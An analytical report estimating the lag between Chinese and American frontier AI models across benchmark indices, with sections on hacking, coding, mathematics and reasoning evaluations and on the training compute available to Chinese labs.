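On September 19, 2024, four months after DeepSeek-V2, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B. It scores 129.3, between OpenAI's GPT-4o from May (128.5) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June (130.0). The lag had fallen from 14 months to three or four.

Much of that fall came from slow American progress. GPT-4o scored less than three points higher than GPT-4, released 14 months earlier, so a Chinese gain of under four points was enough to pass more than a year of American releases. The uncertainty on each score is about as large as these gains. A lag in months isn't very informative when the best American scores rise so slowly.

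Estimates of a model's lag can differ even when they use the same scores, because a Chinese score usually falls between two American records and the lag can be counted from either. Epoch counts from the newest American model that the Chinese one has matched. For Qwen2.5 that is GPT-4o, which gives a lag of 4.2 months. Counting from the first American model that did at least as well, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gives 3.0 months. The true figure is somewhere in between, so it is safer to quote the range.

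### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released R1, its first reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.4), released on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 (142.3), released on December 17. R1 therefore lagged American models by between 1.1 and 4.3 months. If American models had improved in a straight line between those two releases, they would have reached R1's level at the end of October, for a lag of 2.7 months.

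Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, separately calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that R1 was 130 days, or 4.3 months, behind. The 17-benchmark analysis of open and closed models also puts R1 4.3 months behind. This agreement is weaker corroboration than it looks, because all three counts start on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The different tests agree that R1 had caught up with those two models, and the matching gaps follow from the release dates.

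The original V3, released in December 2024, was between 3.5 and 6.2 months behind. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data it scored 132.3, better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and worse than o1-preview. The December 2025 data gives V3 a score of 136.5, level with o1-mini, for a lag of 3.5 months. But that score pools the original with an improved version from March 2025, which had scored 136.2 on its own in the October data.

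Epoch does not name the model behind its four-month minimum. It measures the gap from the newest American record that a Chinese model matched, and by that measure the candidates are V3 at 3.5 months, a July 2025 version of Qwen3 at 4.0, Qwen2.5 at 4.2 and R1 at 4.3. R1 is probably the best candidate for the narrowest gap of the period. It came out five weeks after the first American model that beat it, and apart from V3, whose score is pooled, no other Chinese model in the data to December 2025 came that close.

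### Slipping back in late 2025

The lag grew again after R1. Alibaba's Qwen3, released on April 29, 2025, scored the same as R1, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had come out since. Qwen3 was between 4.4 and 7.5 months behind. DeepSeek's May update to R1 came within a point of o1, which was by then more than five months old. In July, a reasoning version of Qwen3 scored 145.3, between Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 25) and o3 (April 16), which brought the lag back to between 3.3 and 4.0 months.

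The Chinese flagships that followed all scored about the same as the July Qwen3, while OpenAI and Google set new records.

| Release | Chinese model | Score | Best American model at the time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2025 | Qwen3 (reasoning version) | 145.3 | Grok 4 | 147.4 |
| September 24, 2025 | Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| November 6, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
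| December 1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |

By the end of December, no Chinese model in Epoch's data had passed o3, which was then eight and a half months old. Epoch has since rescored several of these models as it added test results. V3.2 gained almost two points but still scored below o3.

CAISI found the same plateau in its own tests. In November it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but still behind the leading American ones and "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, which was released in August. In CAISI's runs of SWE-Bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, the share of tasks solved rose from 25 percent for R1 to 45 percent for R1's May update and 55 percent for V3.1, but K2 Thinking reached only 56 percent.

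CAISI gave no lag in months for K2 Thinking, but its table suggests a lag of at least about five and a half months in software work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which was that much older, solved 67 percent of the bugs in CAISI's test. K2 Thinking was closer to the US models in mathematics, scoring 93 percent on one contest, slightly more than GPT-5, and 84 percent on another, where GPT-5 scored 92. On Epoch's index, K2 Thinking lagged by 6.7 to 7.4 months, about twice as long as the July Qwen3.

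### The first half of 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026. In the scores that Epoch AI published that May, K2.5 beat OpenAI's o3, which was more than nine months older, and Grok 4, from July 2025, but not GPT-5, from August 2025. That put K2.5 between 5.7 and 6.6 months behind.

The lag varied by lab. Z.ai released GLM-5 two weeks after K2.5, and it scored 146.6, below o3, which put it about ten months behind. A lag given for China is that of its best lab at the time, and the best lab kept changing. DeepSeek led in January 2025, Alibaba that summer, and Moonshot for most of 2026.

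In April 2026, four Chinese flagship models came out within 17 days. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored just under GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did best, at 5.0 to 6.4 months behind. Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max the same day as Kimi K2.6, and it scored slightly lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on April 24, and CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind.

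In a July 2026 assessment, CAISI judged that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.2, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, but behind the US frontier. By the time the assessment came out, Moonshot had announced a stronger model.

### Had Kimi K3 caught up?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world on its Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out 37 days and seven days earlier, respectively.

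Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten both American leaders in front-end coding tests run by Arena, a site that ranks models by asking people to choose between anonymous answers. It added that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. In a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that a gap conventionally put at six to eight months had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026).

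The most careful reply, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), calculated the lag on two indices. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, so Fedasiuk's "weeks" is a fair reading of that index. On Epoch's index, K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro and was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

The disagreement is mostly about which tests should count. scaling01 estimates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index, which makes it a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability. Moonshot's own results have a similar slant. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12, but 24 of the 35 test vision or agent work, and none tests long documents, pure reasoning, hacking or serious mathematics. On FrontierMath,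 K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

scaling01 also made a prediction that tests the point. Before any Epoch results for K3 existed, the blogger fitted a formula that converts Artificial Analysis scores into Epoch scores, and the formula gave K3 158.3. The first real results gave 155.5. The miss is inside the formula's 80 percent interval (154.5 to 162.0), so it proves little alone. It does fit the idea that K3 was unusually strong on the kind of work Artificial Analysis tests. One caution applies to the 155.5 as well, since scaling01 computed it from a handful of benchmarks, some of them run by Moonshot.

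Someone who defends "weeks" can answer that customers pay for agent work and coding, and that these matter more to AI research than contest mathematics does. That is a reasonable view of what to measure, but it doesn't support the claim that K3 had caught up in general, and the evidence outside those areas was against it. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found K3 "significantly below" the newest American models at hacking. Chinese models had reached the top five of Arena's overall ranking, but none had taken and held first place, according to State of AI, an annual review of the field. That month Alibaba also previewed Qwen3.8 Max, which the company itself described as second only to Fable 5, according to NDTV.

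Another argument is that the comparison leaves out the strongest American models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of it since February. scaling01 estimated the model's Epoch score at 161 and projected that a Chinese model would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months.

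Events since then suggest that Chinese labs are catching up faster than projected. Fable 5 scores 160 on Epoch's index, almost the same as the estimate for Mythos Preview. By late October, a Moonshot model had beaten Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. If that result carried over to Epoch's index, a Chinese lab reached the Mythos Preview level after about six and a half months. The result may not carry over fully, because K3 had already done better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on Epoch's.

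### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the 64 days

In the two months after K3, Chinese developers mostly released "Flash" models, smaller versions built for speed and low cost, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google released Gemini 4 Argon. Some Chinese commentators began to ask whether progress on domestic models had stalled, and whether new American defenses against distillation were the reason.

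Moonshot ended the lull on October 23 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further training (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Artificial Analysis judged that it would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three once Moonshot published the weights. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Intelligence Index, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored two points below K3.1 Pro (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Opus 5.5 had come out in September, so the lag on that index was between three and seven weeks. The index revision four days later widened the gap in points.

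The revision doesn't affect Raschka's calculation because he uses the Progress Index. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights became public. K3.1 Pro scores 337, which Fable 5.1 reached 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4. By the same method, K3 was 95 days behind in July.

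When lags are this short, the choice of end date matters. K3.1 Pro was only 52 days behind on October 23, when customers could first use it through Moonshot's service. The equivalent figure for K3 is 84 days, while scaling01 estimated 37 to 49 days for the same model on the same day. Both K3 estimates come from Artificial Analysis's scores, one from the Progress Index and the other from the Intelligence Index.

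K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, but Raschka's headline figure for December 3 was 93 days. Both figures count from the day an American model first reached K3.1 Pro's capability level, and the second is higher because 29 more days had passed without a better Chinese release. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. If no other Chinese model overtook K3, the lag rose from 95 days at K3's release to 194 on November 3, then fell to 64 the next day with K3.1 Pro. It would have averaged close to five months over those 14 weeks, although neither model was more than about three months behind on the day its weights came out.

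Epoch's seven-month average is much longer than the gaps at release partly because Epoch measures the gap every day, including during the long waits between Chinese records. The gap at release shows how quickly the best Chinese lab can reproduce an American capability, while the daily average shows how far behind the best Chinese model is at a typical moment.

### The open-weight averages

Epoch AI has also published two average lags for open-weight models, both shorter than its average for Chinese models. In October 2025 it estimated that open models had been 3.5 months behind on average since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It usually rounds this average to three months. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months.

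The October figure is low partly because it counts Meta's models. Until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, Epoch rated Llama 3.1-405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so there was no gap between open and closed models. Epoch's method was also lenient because it counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant, which happens sooner when scores are uncertain.

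The May figure is lenient in a similar way. An open model counts as level with a closed one if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of Epoch's statistical resamplings. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Six months fits the rest of the data better. Open models trailed by eight points on average over the same period, or about seven months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

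The two averages cover different periods and use different rules, so they do not show that the gap grew from three months to four, even though Epoch described the second as slightly larger. Epoch says the May figure may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed labs do not always release their best models. In October, it had warned that its estimate of the gap at that time might be too long, because it did not yet have enough test results to score the newest open models.

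Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months in September 2026. It used a different kind of data, the time horizons estimated by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy. Its estimate is still close to Epoch's and to scaling01's estimate for K3.

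### Is the lag shrinking?

The table lists the estimates. Where it gives a range for one Chinese model, the lower figure is the lag behind the first American model that did at least as well, and the higher figure is the lag behind the newest American model that the Chinese model had outperformed.

| Date | Model | Evaluator or source of scores | Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | Epoch AI | Within a point of GPT-4 | 14 |
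| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | Epoch AI scores | Neighboring American records | 3.0–4.2 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | Epoch AI scores | Neighboring American records | 3.5–6.2 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Epoch AI scores | Neighboring American records | 1.1–4.3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Raschka | Progress Index, at release | 4.3 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 (reasoning) | Epoch AI scores | Neighboring American records | 3.3–4.0 |
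| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Epoch AI scores | Neighboring American records | 6.7–7.4 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Epoch AI scores | Neighboring American records | 5.7–6.6 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Epoch AI scores | Neighboring American records | 5.0–6.4 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Own index, partly held-out tests | 8 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Epoch's index, preliminary score | 4.4–5.3 |
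| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Raschka | Progress Index, at weights release | 3.1 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Progress Index, at weights release | 2.1 |
| December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | Progress Index, on that day | 3.1 |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese model | Epoch AI | Daily average | 7 |
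| 2023 to October 2025 | Best open-weight model | Epoch AI | Average over capability levels | 3.5 |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model | Epoch AI | Daily average, lenient or strict | 4 or 6 |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Mozilla | METR time horizons | 4.4 |

Raschka's three figures for Chinese models fall from 130 days to 95 to 64. They are the best evidence for convergence, but there are only three, and none is from the 18 months between R1 and K3. That period includes the late-2025 plateau, when the lag on Epoch's scores reached seven months. All three figures are also for strong releases, so they show how good the best Chinese launches have become but are weaker evidence about the months in between.

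Epoch's scores cover the missing period, and the trend they show depends on the starting point. From November 2025, each new Moonshot flagship had a shorter lag than the one before. The midpoint of the range fell from about 7 months for K2 Thinking to 6.2, then 5.7, then 4.8 for K3. K3.1 Pro probably continues this improvement, but the trend is limited to Moonshot. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which held the Chinese record for about two weeks in April 2026, was eight months behind. R1 in January 2025 and Qwen3 in July 2025 were both closer to the US frontier than K3, so the lag grew if measured from either of them.

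The forecasts conflict for the same reason. scaling01 fitted trend lines to each country's record-setting models. China's line overtakes the US line in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never does on Epoch's.

No measure that covers the whole period shows the gap closing steadily. Since the autumn of 2024 the lag has ranged from roughly three to ten months, counting weaker flagships such as GLM-5 as well as the best models, except for dips below three months just after the strongest releases. The size of those dips depends on the index. In early December 2026 the best public Chinese model was probably three to six months behind the best public American one. Three months is Raschka's figure, and six allows for tests on which Chinese models have tended to do worse.

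## Is the lag the same for hacking, coding, mathematics and reasoning?

The estimate of three to six months is an average over many kinds of work, and the lag varies widely between them. On one public coding leaderboard, the best Chinese model of August 2026 was about two months behind the American leader. In hacking, Chinese models were mostly four to seven months behind, and in research mathematics more than seven. For safety, the hacking figure matters more than the average, because a model that can break into computers unaided is dangerous even if it is mediocre at everything else.

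### Hacking

The most direct measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, with five tries at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did as well as the best American models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months.

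The gap was wider on a longer test called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model for hacking. The institute's headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

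UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, within a week of its announcement. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and scores how far a model gets toward an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control of a computer. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 did so in none.

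On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable American models had finished it in six and seven. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out, so K3 did less than 60 percent of the work that the American models did.

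K3's shortfall in hacking is much larger in points than in months. Earlier in July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported ExploitBench scores for two models from April, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 about equal at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, from February. K3 beat GLM-5.2 and scored below GPT-5.5, which suggests a lag of roughly three to five months. The estimate is rough because the two sets of runs were not identical (GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in one and 24 in the other), and because K3's overall hacking score rests on ExploitBench alone. The American frontier's ExploitBench score rose from 57 to 76 percent between April and July, so a lag of a few months left K3 unable to do things that American models did about half the time.

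Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. By the company's own figures, it scored 54 percent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, and 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, where Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8 (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026). The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed ones (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits unaided, as Mythos Preview could in April. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing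 closed models, but their finding is consistent with the independent results.

Epoch AI also keeps a version of its index for hacking alone. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) counts back from mid-October, two months after GLM-5.3 was announced. Counting from the August announcement gives a lag of four to five months, close to the British estimate for GLM-5.2.

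### Coding

Chinese models did best at coding, though the evidence conflicts. GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, a leaderboard for difficult software projects, behind Claude Fable 5, which was then two months old. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. scaling01 reports that K3 matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes the low-level programs that make AI chips run fast, a skill directly useful in AI research.

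The gap is also small in web design. On Code Arena, the Arena site's coding leaderboard, Kimi K2.6 was rated 1,529 in April 2026 and Claude Opus 4.7 was rated 1,565 (DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*). On the usual formula for such ratings, a 36-point difference means people would prefer Opus 4.7 about 55 percent of the time.

CAISI's private test, PortBench, suggests the opposite. GLM-5.2 solved 42 percent of the problems and V4 Pro 44 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 61 percent, GPT-5.5 78 percent and Mythos Preview 80 percent. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On SWE-Bench Verified, whose questions are public, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 81 percent, a gap of 6 points compared with 36 on PortBench.

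GLM-5.2 did well on the leaderboard and badly on the private test, so the choice of test explains at least part of the conflict. Z.ai may never have trained the model to translate programs between languages, which is the task in PortBench. If so, the low score reflects that lack of training more than inflated results elsewhere. Either way, a company with an unusual coding job should expect a longer lag than the leaderboards suggest.

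### Mathematics and abstract reasoning

The lag has disappeared in school-level contest mathematics. GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3 percent on CAISI's three contests, and Mythos Preview averaged 97.4 percent. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower, a larger difference than the gap between the two models.

The lag is different in research mathematics. The three main tiers of the FrontierMath benchmark contain 300 problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). A fourth tier contains the 48 hardest problems. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, solved one of them, and AIgazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks* reports that no other Chinese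 open-weight model had solved any. GPT-5 Pro, an older model, solved six in a single run.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch holds back the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. That access could hardly explain the whole American lead, because Chinese models solved almost no problems in either group. K3 narrowed the gap but was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath as a whole.

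There is less evidence on abstract reasoning. The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark is meant to reward reasoning over memorized facts. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that children typically acquire before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of the prize's organizers. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points in CAISI's run, but that result covers only one Chinese model.

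CAISI's later work adds no evidence on abstract reasoning, because none of the 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's overall score tests it. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind the US frontier in April and GLM-5.2 six months behind in June, yet the two models score within about two points of each other on all seven tests outside hacking. Some of the apparent improvement probably comes from CAISI dropping an abstract reasoning test on which V4 Pro had done badly.

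Epoch AI tested visual and spatial reasoning by showing models 60 photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). The lag in research mathematics is similar.

The table sets the lags side by side. They count from release except where it says otherwise.

| Kind of work | Model | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | 4 |
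| Hacking, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | 5 |
| Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Just under 7 |
| Hacking, simulated network | DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | More than 7 |
| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Barry | 4–5 at release, 6–7 in October |
| Coding, FrontierSWE | GLM-5.3 | KrASIA | At least 2 |
| Coding, PortBench | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | More than 4 |
| Research mathematics | Kimi K3 | scaling01 | More than 7 |
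| Visual and spatial reasoning | Open-weight models | Epoch AI | About 7 |
| Overall index | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 |

### Why the lag varies

Saturated tests explain the mathematics results well, since the American lead reappears on harder problems. Some coding tests are saturated too. GLM-5.3 scored 88 on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and 28 on version 3.0, according to company figures in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The older version leaves little room for a better model to score much higher. But saturation can't explain GLM-5.3's second place on FrontierSWE or Kimi's ratings on Code Arena, because both compare models directly with one another and neither has a maximum score.

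Training priorities probably explain those results, and the best evidence comes from hacking. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, the large network that a developer builds first and then refines. Z.ai says all of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The company had the model practice hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its launch post, Z.ai calls the hacking skills "emergent", which would make them partly a by-product of training on code. Either way, ExploitBench scores doubled in two months without a new base model. Z.ai reported both the score and the explanation, though the outside tests confirm that the gain was real.

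K3 also fits this account. It was much larger than GLM-5.3 and excellent at coding, but a month earlier it had been far weaker at hacking, and Moonshot published no hacking results for it. This doesn't prove that Moonshot neglected hacking. If priorities are the main cause, though, it is hard to predict how long a lag in hacking will last, because a lab that decides to train for hacking can make up several months quickly.

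The case that a shortage of compute holds Chinese models back on long tasks is weaker. It starts from the British institute's finding that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on the long network attack. The institute considers the second figure less reliable because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether models stall because they lack a hacking skill or because they lose track of a long plan.

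Compute during the test was not the obstacle, since every model had the same limit of 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before stalling. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. Compute could still matter in training, because models learn long tasks by attempting them repeatedly and Chinese labs have less compute for this. China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and the United States 72 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But Chinese models do well on FrontierSWE, which also consists of long projects, so task length alone doesn't seem to hold them back.

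The Decoder suggests distillation as another possible explanation for K3's lag in hacking. A model that learned partly from American models' answers would learn least in areas where those models refuse to answer, such as hacking. No test has isolated this effect, and GLM-5.3's rapid gain shows that a Chinese lab can overcome it.

### Biology, long research and safeguards

The evidence is weakest for biology, which may matter as much as hacking. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions but checked only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. The one result on the lag is vague. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

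These lags also don't cover research that takes weeks. The simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and a FrontierMath problem would take hours or days. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, the closed models did best on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those. On the tax benchmark that the data company Surge AI publishes alongside its *DAYJOB*, K3 scored 12 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 9 percent. The American model Grok 4.7 did no better than K3, so low scores on this benchmark are not limited to Chinese models. These results suggest a longer lag on extended work, but nobody has converted them into a lag in months.

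For the hacking capability tests, CAISI and the British institute used versions of the American models with system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. The public versions have these safeguards on, so an ordinary customer who wanted help with an attack would get less from an American model than its score implies. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For that customer the lag is therefore shorter than the measured one, and K3 or GLM-5.3 could even be more useful than an American model. The measured lag is the right one for critical attempts, because a developer can run its own model with the safeguards off.

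## How much computing power did Chinese labs have?

By the end of 2025 China had about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Its labs had trained their flagship models with between a twentieth and a quarter of the compute that OpenAI probably used for GPT-5. These training figures leave out the compute that companies need for experiments and for serving customers. The national total limits what Chinese companies can do at home, but they can rent more abroad.

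### Single training runs

Anyone can estimate the compute used in a training run if the developer publishes how many tokens of text the model was trained on and how many parameters it uses for each token. In most recent Chinese models, these active parameters are a small part of the total. Each one needs about six operations per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. DeepSeek V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI puts the run at 3.4 × 10^24 and grades the estimate "Confident".

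American companies rarely publish either number for their closed models, so Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 "Speculative".

| Model | Release | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Grade | GPT-5's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 | Confident | 19 |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | 4.4 | Likely | 15 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 15 | Speculative | 4 |
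| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 10 | Calculated from published figures | 7 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | Likely | 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 0.13 |

Grok 4's training run used about 120 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking's, but Grok 4 scored only two points higher on Epoch AI's index. Epoch's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 are inefficient for their size, so GPT-5 is the better comparison. Even GPT-4, from early 2023, probably took five times as much compute to train as K2 Thinking, though K2 Thinking scored 19 points higher.

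A training run's size shows only the minimum computing power its developer had access to, so a small run doesn't prove that the developer was short of chips. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train, about the same as the Chinese flagships of 2025, and scored about the same as DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had far more computing power than that but chose not to use it on this model.

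Fewer figures are available for 2026, but DeepSeek disclosed enough about V4 Pro to repeat the calculation. DeepSeek says the model has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion for each token. The technical comparison *DeepSeek V4* gives 33 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, nearly three times V3's total. This excludes the reinforcement learning that follows, which for the earlier V3.2 used more than 10 percent as much computing power as the main run.

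For Kimi K3, only the hardware has been reported, and the chip model is disputed. Moonshot trained it on 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud, according to a Bloomberg story that The Next Web summarizes. Several sources told Bloomberg that the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s and wouldn't name the chip, but it didn't deny the number. If they were H200s running at a third of their peak speed, the cluster could have completed a training run of GPT-5's estimated size in just under four months. A run of Grok 4's size would have taken more than two years. Training in 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek does, could cut those times by up to half. So unless Moonshot also used many other chips, K3's run was probably no more than two or three times the size of GPT-5's.

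### What the companies could spend

Developers use most of their research compute on experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch found this to be true of MiniMax and Z.ai as well as the American companies. A lab with little compute can still do one good final run, but it can't test as many ideas first.

Measured by spending, the shortage looks severe. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. The ratio may be somewhat too high. The two Chinese companies' disclosures didn't cover all of 2025, so in a related analysis Epoch AI used MiniMax's spending for the year to September 2025 and Z.ai's for the year to June. If the Anthropic comparison uses the same periods, it compares Anthropic's spending for all of 2025 with the Chinese companies' spending over earlier periods, when all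 of these companies were spending less.

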